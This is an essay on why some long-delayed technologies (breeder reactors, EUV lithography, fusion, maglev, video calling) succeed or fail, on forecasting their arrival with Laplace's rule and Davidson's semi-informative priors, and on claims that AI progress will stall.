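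Subsidies explain part of this, because solar power got far more of them than breeder reactors did. But the price of solar panels had already fallen more than tenfold by 2000, before Germany's big subsidies began. A panel factory can also test a change on thousands of cells within weeks. Breeder engineers in six countries had 19 major reactors to learn from over six decades, and each flaw in a full-size plant could take years to find and fix.

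### Two kinds of lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer. This is called lithography, and shorter wavelengths print finer details. The smallest feature is about

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The number k depends on the printing process and is hard to push below 0.3. Ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres, with an NA of 1.35, can therefore print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres, with an NA of 0.33, can print about 12.

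In 1972 researchers at MIT proposed printing circuits with X-rays, at a wavelength of around one nanometre. No practical lens could focus them, so engineers held the mask just above the wafer and let it cast a shadow. The mask therefore had to be the same size as the circuit. Ordinary lithography machines shrink the pattern, usually fourfold, so an 8-nanometre error on the mask becomes a 2-nanometre error on the chip. With X-rays the error stayed at 8 nanometres. The mask was also a membrane only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, so it bent easily.

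Companies tried several X-ray sources, and IBM installed a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, at a chip plant, but none of these sources solved the mask problem. Meanwhile, ordinary lithography repeatedly outlasted predictions of its end. Engineers moved to shorter ultraviolet wavelengths and later put water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers could always get the next generation of chips by improving machines they already understood, and by about 2000 most had lost interest in X-rays.

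EUV lithography got round the mask problem because mirrors can reflect EUV light, so engineers could again shrink the pattern. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, about 2% of the light (0.7^11) is left.

The light source therefore had to be extremely bright, but for years it produced less than a tenth of the power needed. The solution was to hit 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. The Dutch manufacturer ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company and helped pay for the research. Factories began mass-producing chips with EUV in 2019, more than a decade later than the industry had first hoped.

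By then, chipmakers using the older technology, 193-nanometre light, had to expose the finest layers three or four times, and every exposure added cost and errors. The older technology had still been easy to improve when X-ray lithography was competing with it, but it was getting expensive by the time EUV was.

Researchers first called EUV "soft X-ray projection lithography", and changed the name partly to distance it from the older X-ray lithography. A 1985 prediction that manufacturers would print chips with X-rays could therefore be considered partly right.

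### Trials, units and learning

These two pairs suggest five possible explanations:

1. Each trial was short and cheap.
2. Manufacturers could make many identical units instead of large, one-off projects.
3. At least one route avoided the main barrier.
4. The established rival stopped improving quickly.
5. Developers could change the goal, or sell an early version to someone else.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) models a technology as a set of parts, each with a cost. In the model, an inventor picks a part at random and replaces it, along with every part that depends on it. The new costs are random, and the inventor keeps the change only if the total cost falls.

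Suppose a design has one part, with a cost c between 0 and 1, and each attempt to improve it produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The chance of an improvement is c, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. Each attempt therefore reduces the cost by about c²/2, and after t attempts the cost is roughly proportional to 1/t. Improvement slows because a better design is harder to beat.

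If d parts have to change together, their new costs must add up to less than the old ones. The chance of that is proportional to the old total raised to the power d, so it shrinks much faster as the design improves. The cost is then roughly proportional to

1 / t^(1/γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The table takes γ as 1.

| Parts that change together | Cost after doubling the number of attempts | Increase in attempts needed to cut the cost tenfold |
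|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the earlier cost | 10 times |
| 3 | 79% | 1,000 times |
| 6 | 89% | 1 million times |

A technology's long-run rate of improvement depends on how tightly its parts are connected, and especially on the part that is hardest to improve, but not on the total number of parts. If that hardest part dominates the cost, the technology barely improves for long periods and then improves suddenly. EUV's light source behaved a bit like that.

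The model leaves out that real engineers don't choose changes at random and can redesign the connections between parts. McNerney and colleagues had not yet tested it on real designs. For workaround arguments, its biggest omission is a lower limit on costs, which in the model can always fall towards zero. Nothing in it corresponds to wave drag or to the energy needed to make hydrogen, so it can explain why a technology improves slowly but not why it might stop improving.

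*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies ranging from small devices to power stations. Those with smaller units generally got cheaper faster and spread faster. Among 350 power projects, larger hydroelectric, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants tended to have worse cost overruns, but larger solar and wind farms did not, because a bigger farm just has more of the same units.

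The relationships are fairly weak. Unit size accounts for about a third of the variation in how fast costs fell, and unit cost for about a fifth of the variation in how fast technologies spread. Cars are small compared with power stations, but they spread slowly because they needed roads. Nuclear power spread with strong government support even as it got more expensive. Wilson and colleagues measured speed as the time a technology took to go from 1% to 50% of its market, which excludes technologies that never caught on, so their result is better evidence about how quickly successful technologies spread than about which ones succeed.

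*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt 2020) adds a second consideration, how much each unit has to be adapted to its site. In Roberts's interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt gives a simple test of complexity: whether you can change one part without redesigning the rest. A phone still works with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but putting longer blades on a wind turbine may mean redesigning the rest of it. A solar panel is simple and looks much the same in India as in Switzerland, while a nuclear plant is complex and often needs changes for its site.

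However, a product can be too simple to improve. Schmidt doubts that even a robot could make stone axes much cheaper, because making one takes only about five steps. Solar modules have a simple design but take hundreds of steps to manufacture, and most of the savings came from improving those steps. For example, factories learned to cut silicon into thinner slices and waste less of it.

Richard Nelson, the economist who recommended funding parallel prototypes, puts more weight on the quality of the evidence from each trial. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) asks why computing and parts of medicine have advanced so much while teaching has barely changed. Money is part of the answer, but many problems remain unsolved even though solving them would make someone rich. He argues that know-how grows fastest where people can run controlled trials away from everyday use,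 get clear results and repeat them elsewhere.

Ships' doctors learned that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anybody had heard of vitamins, because lime juice is a well-defined treatment and sailors either got scurvy or didn't. It is harder to find better teaching methods this way. A method that succeeds in one school often fails in the next, nobody can say exactly what the first teacher did differently, and the benefits may take years to appear.

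Fast testing helps to explain why EUV lithography succeeded even though it is an exception to the rule about small, simple units. Each machine costs well over $100 million and has around 100,000 parts. Engineers could test the light source on its own and find out the same day whether a change had made it brighter. In contrast, they have to run a whole breeder reactor plant for years to learn how reliable it is.

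### Rivals and changed goals

Hydrogen cars and superconducting computers show that cheap trials and identical units aren't enough to get round a barrier. Carmakers can test a fuel cell quickly and build thousands of them, but the cars all depend on a supply of hydrogen. Of every 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity used to make hydrogen, about 70 end up in the gas, about 60 remain after compression and delivery, and the fuel cell and motor turn only about 30 into movement. A battery car turns more than 70 into movement and can charge at home. As batteries got cheaper, hydrogen lost most of its remaining advantage, which was quick refuelling.

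IBM spent more than a decade trying to build a computer from superconducting circuits, which switched extremely fast but had to be cooled with liquid helium. It ended most of that work in 1983, when silicon chips were getting faster every year without that cooling.

An established technology's rate of improvement can matter more than the size of its lead. Suppose a new technology costs ten times as much as the old one, and its cost falls by 10% a year. If the old one's cost stays the same, the new one catches up in about 22 years. If the old one gets 5% cheaper each year, catching up takes about 43 years, and if both get 10% cheaper each year, the new one never catches up.

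Maglev trains have struggled to compete with conventional high-speed trains and planes. Magnets hold a maglev above its track, which eliminates wheel friction, and a Japanese test train reached 603 kilometres an hour in 2015. But a maglev can't use existing track. A conventional high-speed train can run on a new line for most of its journey and then use old rails into the city centre, and for longer trips people can fly. Shanghai has had a 30-kilometre maglev line since the early 2000s, but no country has yet opened a high-speed maglev line between cities. In 2025 the company building one from Tokyo to Nagoya raised its cost estimate to about ¥11 trillion, twice the original figure, and it doesn't expect to open the line before the mid-2030s. Most of that line is in tunnels, so a conventional one through the same mountains would also have been expensive.

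A better magnet wouldn't help maglev much. In *Five technological achievements! (That we won't see any time soon.)*, Muir (2025) imagines a material that superconducts at room temperature, costs about as much as silver and is as brittle as zinc. He thinks it would make maglev more competitive, but still niche. He also expects airships to stay in their niches, because they are much slower than planes and much more expensive than trains or lorries.

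Technologies that arrived late often succeeded first in an easier use, as solar cells did. The successful type of obesity drug began as a treatment for diabetes, a disease for which doctors were already prescribing injections. Moderna, which made one of the first two mRNA vaccines, originally hoped to use mRNA for treatments that patients would take repeatedly. Such treatments need larger doses and raise more safety problems than a vaccine, which people take only a few times.

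Developers of driverless cars mostly gave up on a car that could go anywhere and instead offered rides in parts of cities they had mapped in detail. Changing the goal can be a reasonable way to start a business, but it can also be a way to avoid admitting failure. Supporters of breeder reactors, for example, now recommend similar reactors for destroying nuclear waste. Cochran and colleagues cite a 1996 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that this would be very expensive and could take hundreds of years.

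Developers of cellulosic ethanol had a goal that was hard to change. In 2007 the US Congress called for 16 billion gallons a year of fuel from materials such as straw and wood by 2022. Regulators eventually lowered the 2022 requirement to 630 million gallons, and suppliers met nearly all of that with gas from landfills and farm waste. Despite a guaranteed market, straw remained hard to collect and its fibres hard to break down.

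Sometimes developers only have to wait for somebody else to remove the barrier. The essayist Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that people often predict correctly what will become possible but get the date wrong. AT&T showed its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair and began selling the service in 1970. Each call used about as much network capacity as a hundred voice calls, and hardly anyone subscribed. Four decades later, people had broadband and cameras in their phones for other reasons, so video calls cost almost nothing extra.

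Gwern's examples come mostly from computing, where components kept getting cheaper regardless of what any one company did. Most are also ideas that eventually worked, so they can't show how many failed ideas are merely early. Still, they suggest that when a technology has a long record of failure, it is useful to ask whether the missing prerequisite is getting cheaper.

### Were these explanations fitted afterwards?

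An outcome is easy to explain once you know it. If Superphénix had run well, people might now say that breeders succeeded because large plants bring economies of scale, as many nuclear engineers expected. Gwern recalls people saying that videophones failed because nobody wanted to put on make-up before answering a call, an explanation that sounded convincing until video calls became common.

One way to check is to judge every case on all five explanations, instead of using whichever fits. The judgements below are rough, and "yes" means the factor favoured the technology's arrival.

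| Technology | Cheap, quick trials | Many identical units | A route past the main barrier | Rival no longer improving fast | Goal could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder reactors | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cellulosic ethanol | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Maglev trains | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hydrogen cars | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Superconducting computers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
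| X-ray lithography | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Solar cells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV lithography | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| mRNA vaccines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Driverless taxis | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obesity drugs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video calling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Cheap, quick trials were about as common among the failures as among the late arrivals. Identical units separate the groups better, since five of the six late arrivals had them and only two of the failures did. Every late arrival had a route past its barrier and no failure did, but this is nearly circular, because a technology that arrived must have got past its barrier somehow. The explanations that fit best are also the hardest to judge without knowing the result.

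The classes in Vaclav Smil's book on failed inventions have a similar limitation. They describe how things turned out, so nobody in 1955 could have used them to predict what would happen to breeders. According to Rao's *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Smil separates inventions that people welcomed and later regretted, such as leaded petrol, from those that never lived up to their promise, such as airships, and those that people are still waiting for, such as travel in vacuum tubes. A review quoted by the publisher, Penguin Random House, also lists nuclear fission and supersonic flight among the disappointments and fusion among the inventions still awaited. Smil's first class does add an outcome missing from the six codes, in which a technology works but later has to be withdrawn.

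Forecasters could have measured some of the five factors in advance. The price and duration of a trial and the likely number of units are known once somebody has built a prototype. In principle, engineers can also map which parts of a design depend on each other, though Malhotra and Schmidt say researchers still need a systematic way to measure complexity.

A rival technology's past rate of improvement is easy to look up, but nobody can be sure it will continue. In lithography, assuming that the old method would keep improving would have been more accurate than the experts' repeated predictions that it was about to stop.

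Shared barriers are sometimes visible early too. In 1956 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear programme and had already tried a sodium-cooled reactor for a submarine, called such reactors "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair. That was a good forecast of the next fifty years, although he couldn't have known how much uranium prospectors would find. But a barrier can also look shared when it isn't, as the hidden pocket in KRAS shows.

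Whether a goal can change is the hardest factor to measure, because a determined company can nearly always think of another customer. It is a fair test only if someone names in advance the customer and the price they would pay.

A better test would use cases that are still open. Small modular reactors are a good one, since their makers hope to turn nuclear power from a series of large projects into a factory product. If unit size matters as much as it appears to in Wilson and colleagues' data, then once a factory has made a few dozen reactors, each should cost noticeably less than the one before. Muir has also put dates on his predictions. He will concede that he was wrong about fusion if, by 2050, a commercial plant sells electricity for no more than three times the price of its most expensive main competitor.

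### A checklist for new claims

Someone who hears that a technology will get round its obstacle, or that it never will, can ask:

1. **What exactly has to work, at what price and by when?** Check whether the claim is about the goal or a particular device.
2. **How long does one informative trial take?** Divide the time available by the answer. If that leaves three trials, the plan depends on getting nearly everything right first time.
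3. **How many identical units will anyone make?** Ask as well whether engineers can improve one part without redesigning the others.
4. **What problem would remain if the best-known one disappeared?** If every route still has it, the number of routes means little.
5. **How fast is the rival improving?** Compare the new technology with the rival's likely price on the day it arrives.
6. **Who would buy a worse version today?** Name the buyer and the price.
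7. **What has changed since the last failure?** A cheaper component or a new measurement is a good answer, and more enthusiasm is a bad one.

Questions 4 and 5 deserve the most weight, because all six failures in the table did badly on both. They are also the easiest to answer with hindsight, so it helps to write down the answers before the result is known.

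## What a long record of failure says about the future

In a simple model of repeated attempts, how much 75 years of failure alone should change our expectations for a technology depends heavily on how hard it looked before anybody tried. Some people conclude from such a record that the technology will always fail, and others that success must be close by now.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

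(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule of succession amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. From 5,000 years of sunrises, Laplace got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, according to Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*. Zabell (1989) traces the long debate about whether the rule justifies such confidence.

For a technology that has never worked, s is 0, so the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the coming year. After 75 failed years, that is 1 in 77. Before the first year, when n is also 0, the rule gives any new technology a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Hardly any ambitious projects succeed that quickly. Because the rule's early forecasts are far too high, its later ones tend to be too high as well.

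The answer also depends on how one divides up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 10 in 21, or nearly half. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that gives the same answer however one divides the record. After T years without a success, the chance of one in the next t years is t/(T + t). Fusion has gone 75 years without a success, so the formula gives it a 25% chance in the next 25 years. They warn that the formula is still too optimistic when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short.

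### Davidson's method

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon AI might match people at virtually any cognitive task, for no more money than a person would cost. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, kept Laplace's trials but let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. Call it 1/X. The imaginary record then has one success and X − 1 failures instead of one of each. After n real failures, the chance that the next year succeeds is 1/(X + n), and the chance that it fails is (X + n − 1)/(X + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for m years in a row cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves a chance of success of

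m / (m + n + X − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. The chance of having succeeded reaches 50% after X − 1 years, so choosing X = 100 means believing, before anyone starts, that the technology is as likely as not to arrive within 99 years.

Davidson calls the imaginary success a virtual success. The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the less a record of failure lowers the estimated chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts from a yearly chance of 1/100. With one virtual success, a hundred years of failure lower the chance to 1/200, but with ten they lower it only to 1/110. Davidson prefers to use between a half and one virtual success.

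AI research is usually dated from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without success. With X = 300, the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule gives 20%. Davidson also counted trials by growth in the number of researchers, which raised the 4% to 8%, and by growth in the computing power used to develop AI systems, which raised it to 15%. Both were growing fast, so each year contained more trials. A weighted average, with some weight on AI of this kind being impossible, gave a central forecast of 8% and a range from 1% to 18%.

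In late 2026 that central forecast looks much too low, because AI systems can now do a good deal of the work of programmers and mathematicians. It hasn't strictly failed, since no AI system yet does everything in Davidson's definition, and things with an 8% chance do happen. Meanwhile, the simple formula's forecast has dropped by more than a third during the years in which AI improved fastest, simply because time has passed. By the end of 2026 there will be 70 failed years and ten left, which gives 10/379, or 2.6%.

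Davidson meant the method only as a starting point. It describes what someone might reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had succeeded. It deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. It was a defensible first guess in 2021, but anyone who used it on its own today would be ignoring nearly all the evidence.

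### Fusion after 75 years

For fusion power we can count 75 failed years from the early 1950s and ask about the next 25, to around 2051.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 25 years of effort | Chance in the next 25 years, after 75 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 96% | 25% |
| 1/50 | 34% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 20% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 8% | 6% |

Past failures change the forecast most for people who expected quick success. Someone who started with a first-trial probability of 1/300 didn't expect a fusion plant by now, so they learn little from its absence. Davidson finds the same for AI, where 64 years of failure lower the 16-year forecast only from 1.6% to 1.5% if the first-trial probability is 1/1000. Someone who cites decades of failure to justify giving a technology a 1% chance is therefore relying mostly on an earlier belief that it was very hard.

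None of these figures is a reason to think fusion is due. At X = 100, it would take another 174 years for the chance of success to reach 50%. With half a virtual success instead of one, the 13% drops to about 9%.

The count also gives every year the same weight, however much work was done in it. If the next 25 years bring as much work on fusion as 50 years at the old rate, the 13% becomes 22%. Davidson would resist adding up effort like this, and prefers to count percentage increases in the total so far, because nobody knows even roughly how much work a hard goal will take. On that view, a field that has already done a lot of work has to do a lot more to add each new trial.

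### A list of successes

Everything so far depends on X, and Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for it is weak. Lacking data on how often research fields reach their ambitious goals, the supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* uses a list of about ten successes. For example, physicists went from not knowing about electrons in 1895 to a nearly complete theory of the basic forces by 1970. Steam engines went on sale in 1712 and supplied 80% of American power by 1860. The successes took 78 years on average, which on its face suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

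Davidson recognised that a list of successes selects on the outcome, so he divided the estimate by three. The result was 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years.

The factor of three is a guess. The dates are also flexible, since the period for aviation ends with the jumbo jet and the Moon landing but could have ended with the first airliner. Physicists in 1895 were not trying to reach the theory of 1970, so it is odd to count that theory as a goal they achieved. Davidson concedes a similar point, that goals announced in advance may do worse than open-ended exploration.

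Other comparisons gave similar figures. Mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any year, according to data from AI Impacts, though Davidson thought them the least relevant comparison. If researchers began work on ten world-changing technologies, each with a first-trial probability of 1/50, the formula would predict nearly two successes in the first decade. The historical rate has been much lower. Davidson settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100.

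The scored forecast lists suggested that about one in three serious technologies becomes practical within a few decades, which implies a somewhat higher chance for fusion. If "a few decades" means the first 30 years of effort, X is 61, and fusion's chance of becoming practical by 2051 is about 16%. But most topics on those lists were far less ambitious than a fusion plant, so an X of 100 or more seems fairer.

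### Adding a chance of "never"

Davidson's basic formula implies that every technology arrives eventually if people keep trying. That overstates the chances, since some things can't be done. Arbital makes a similar criticism of Laplace's sunrise calculation, saying that he should perhaps have given extra weight to "the sun always rises" and "the sun never rises".

The correction is easy. Let q be the chance, before anyone starts, that the technology will never arrive. After n failed years it becomes

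q / [q + (1 − q) × (X − 1)/(X + n − 1)]

A technology that will arrive one day has a (X − 1)/(X + n − 1) chance of failing for n years first. For X = 100 and n = 75, that chance is 57%. Long failure is therefore quite likely whether or not the technology will ever arrive, so it is weak evidence for "never". It raises a 20% starting chance of "never" to only about 31%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of "never" after 75 failures, starting from 20% | Chance of success in the next 25 years |
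|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 24% | 5% |
| 1/100 | 31% | 9% |
| 1/50 | 39% | 10% |
| 1/10 | 70% | 7% |
| 1/2 | 95% | 1% |

The last column rises and then falls. People who were sure that success would come quickly, if it came at all, should have mostly given up by now, so their forecast is now lower than that of someone who always expected a long wait. Davidson found the same pattern for AI and took the huge jumps towards "never" as a strong reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

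Alchemy is a more extreme case, since people tried to make gold for about 1,400 years, from Zosimos to Newton. With X = 100 and the same 20%, someone in 1700 should have put the chance of "never" at 79%. This is probably too high, because it counts a year of work by a few scattered alchemists the same as a year of modern research. The record of failure would still have left a fair amount of doubt, whereas someone who knew a little nuclear physics could have ruled out making gold in a furnace at once.

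Fusion is physically possible, since it powers the Sun. A claim that it will "never" work would have to mean that no fusion plant ever becomes practical, perhaps because cheaper sources of power always meet demand first.

### Why open cases can't settle it

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they follow cancer patients after treatment. Some patients are cured and others will relapse. If π is the cured share and S(t) is the share of uncured patients who haven't yet relapsed after t years, then the share of all patients without a relapse is

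π + (1 − π) × S(t)

With long enough follow-up, nearly everyone who is going to relapse has done so. The curve showing the share of patients who haven't relapsed then flattens, and its height gives the share who are cured. Before that, a cured patient looks the same as one who will relapse next year.

A technology that will never arrive corresponds to a cured patient, and a fusion plant that hasn't arrived yet is a censored case. Suppose we follow 100 technologies. The table compares two possible worlds. In the first, all 100 eventually arrive and X is about 113. In the second, 30 never arrive, the rest are easier, and X is about 57.

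| Years of effort | Still open if all arrive eventually | Still open if 30 never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 82 | 78 |
| 50 | 69 | 67 |
| 75 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 53 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 34 |

Luck alone would typically move most of these counts by four or five, so we couldn't tell the two worlds apart from a century of records. Most modern technologies have a much shorter record. In Japan's national surveys, the share of unrealised topics stopped shrinking at 30%, which looks like a plateau, but a few decades is too short to rule out that some of those topics will be realised later.

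A technology that is still impractical after 75 years has a 12% chance of succeeding in the next 25 if every technology eventually succeeds, and an 8% chance if some never do. That difference would rarely change an investor's mind. But claims about what people will eventually achieve, such as Bostrom's conjecture, depend entirely on what share of technologies never succeed. We can't determine that share by counting failures. We need to know about the technologies themselves, such as whether a law forbids one or whether its cost can't fall.

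### Are years of research like repeated trials?

The obvious objection is that research isn't a series of identical trials. Each year builds on the last, and nobody could have built a fusion plant or a human-level AI in the first year, however lucky they were. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* goes further, calling the approach "useless" and doubting that a "first trial" has a sensible probability or any bearing on later ones.

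A forecaster who can't imagine the first year can set X just as well by naming the time by which success seemed as likely as not, which solves part of the problem.

One of Davidson's three replies to the rest is to start counting trials later, once success had become conceivable. Another is that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a spread of possible arrival dates, and that other reasonable spreads would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, though Davidson admits that the argument for this isn't watertight.

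The most convincing reply is a model in which several separate problems all have to be solved. This rightly makes early success very unlikely. Davidson kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25% and compared the forecasts for AI by 2036. The chance was 4.2% with one problem, 5.4% with two, and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast goes up because the hundred-year total is fixed, so lowering the chance in the early years raises it in later ones.

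But this works only if the forecaster has no idea how many problems are left. Davidson also considered a case where three independent problems are known to remain, each after 64 years of failure. Because all three have to be solved, the chance of success in the next 16 years under Laplace's rule falls from 20% to 0.8%. Assuming independence is pessimistic, since a better material or a richer sponsor can help with several problems at once.

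Fusion shows how awkward it is to forecast from a long record of failure. We know some of the problems that remain, including breeding tritium and finding a wall that survives the neutrons, which is a reason to lower the forecast. But nobody has yet had a plant in which to work on either problem at full scale, so the past 75 years hardly tested them, and their difficulty is still mostly unknown.

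### When to stop counting years

Davidson says the method isn't much use in two situations. In the first, someone can measure progress towards the goal and the measure rises steadily, as the number of transistors on a chip did. In the second, success would have obvious forerunners. We can be sure that there will be no large city on Mars in five years, whatever probability a formula gives, because nobody has started building one.

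Counting years of failure can miss progress, as it would have with solar cells. By 2000, they had existed for 46 years without competing as a source of ordinary electricity. With X = 100, the formula would have given them a 12% chance of becoming practical in the next twenty years. But panel prices had long been falling steeply, and extending that trend would have produced a far better forecast. Price was a good measure because it was the main obstacle and people knew roughly how low it had to go.

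Fusion's triple product was a worse guide, because its rapid growth stopped in the 1990s, and even continued growth would not have shown what the electricity would cost. For KRAS there was no gradual progress to measure, since a drug either had somewhere to bind or it didn't. In such cases, the number of years of failure may be about the best guide available.

We now have many measurements of what AI systems can do, and they should count for much more than the number of years since the Dartmouth workshop. Whether the trends in these measurements will continue is a separate question.

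Between these extremes, new evidence can adjust the count without replacing it. Take the 9% chance that fusion becomes practical by 2051, which assumes X = 100 and makes some allowance for "never". Suppose the SPARC tokamak has a 95% chance of exceeding a gain of 1 if fusion will be practical by then, and a 70% chance if it won't. These numbers are invented, but they reflect that many people expect SPARC to work. Success would raise the 9% only to between 11% and 12%, because success was likely in either case. A clear failure would cut the estimate to below 2%.

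## Claims that AI progress will stall

For more than a decade, AI systems have improved largely because developers trained bigger neural networks on more data with more computing power, which researchers call scaling. People who expect progress to stall usually argue that developers will run out of something scaling requires, such as text, electricity, chips or money. Others argue that there is something language models could never learn, however big they got.

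A recent version of this argument comes from AI100, a Stanford University project that asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that the panel concluded in November that new high-quality data is running short and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. But the panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason to drive the next phase. It is predicting that one way of improving AI will stop working, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will stop improving.

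Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, reply to such worries in an online supplement, *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* They aren't sure that any obstacles remain. If some do, they think researchers "will probably surmount them", because the field is good at this and far more people work in it than in 2012. Their evidence is AlexNet, which transformed image recognition in 2012, AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and GPT-3, which wrote fluent text in 2020. All three are obstacles that fell, so this is selection on the outcome. (Yudkowsky and Soares take no comfort in this record, since they think that only a ban would stop the research.)

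In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, complains that every few months the public decides AI is "hitting a wall", while its measured abilities keep rising smoothly. He concedes that this trend is "not certain" to continue, but gives weight to its "decade-long track record". He also expects AI to speed up its own development, since it already writes much of Anthropic's code. Anthropic needs investors to believe that AI will keep improving, though that doesn't make the trend wrong.

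### Barriers that people named in advance

A fairer test uses barriers that people identified before anyone knew whether they would hold. The seven barriers below come from well-known disputes, so they can't show how often such barriers hold in general.

| Date | Who named it | Barrier | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician | Translation needs knowledge of the world that nobody could write down for a machine | Fell to another route |
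| 1997 | Piet Hut, an astrophysicist | Go is so hard that a computer might need a century to win | Fell to another route in 2016 |
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | Text can't teach a model simple everyday physics | Original example fell to the expected route |
| 2022 | Epoch AI | High-quality text will run out before 2026 | Text is scarce, but other routes kept progress going |
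| February 2024 | Elon Musk | Electricity for AI chips will run short in 2025 | Still slows construction |
| June 2024 | Epoch AI again | Models will use up all public human text between 2026 and 2032 | Open |
| July 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | AI struggles with long-term memory and planning | Partly fallen |

Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine would need an encyclopaedia of such facts, and thought it absurd to expect one. He was right that translation takes knowledge of the world, but language models acquired that knowledge by learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. In 2018, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that a system like this has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people" (quoted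 in a book excerpt in Fortune, 2026).

AlphaGo won by combining search with neural networks that had learned which moves looked promising. Forecasts about games have also been too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

LeCun claimed that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a much larger text model would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object, mostly because of more of the same training. His broader view that language models understand the physical world poorly is harder to dismiss.

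The data barrier has the best-documented history. In 2022, Epoch AI projected that high-quality text would run out around 2024, but called its assumption of no major innovations in data efficiency "unrealistic". *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because filtered web pages had turned out to be good training material. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on the study, still warned that the field might struggle to keep up its pace once the text was gone (PBS, 2024).

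Developers have since found several ways to extend the supply of training data. They buy text that isn't online: 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports AI companies ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time. They also manufacture data. At Snorkel AI, experts write rules that software uses to label or generate examples, and the company's revenue grew 18-fold in a year (姚, 2026, *大模型竞争进入下半场*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paid for a comparison of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data accounted for more of the progress than better designs did, and that most of the gain came from filtering and synthetic data (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

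The bigger change was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers also let models reason for longer before answering. Neither method needs much new human text, but the text shortage remains. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and China's government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output may also accumulate those models' errors.

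Musk was partly right about electricity. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Developers have responded partly by generating electricity on site, which is the market for Boom Supersonic's turbines. Models kept improving despite the shortage. Local opposition may be a harder problem, since US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures this autumn. If that opposition spread widely enough to stop construction, AI would be "held back by choice".

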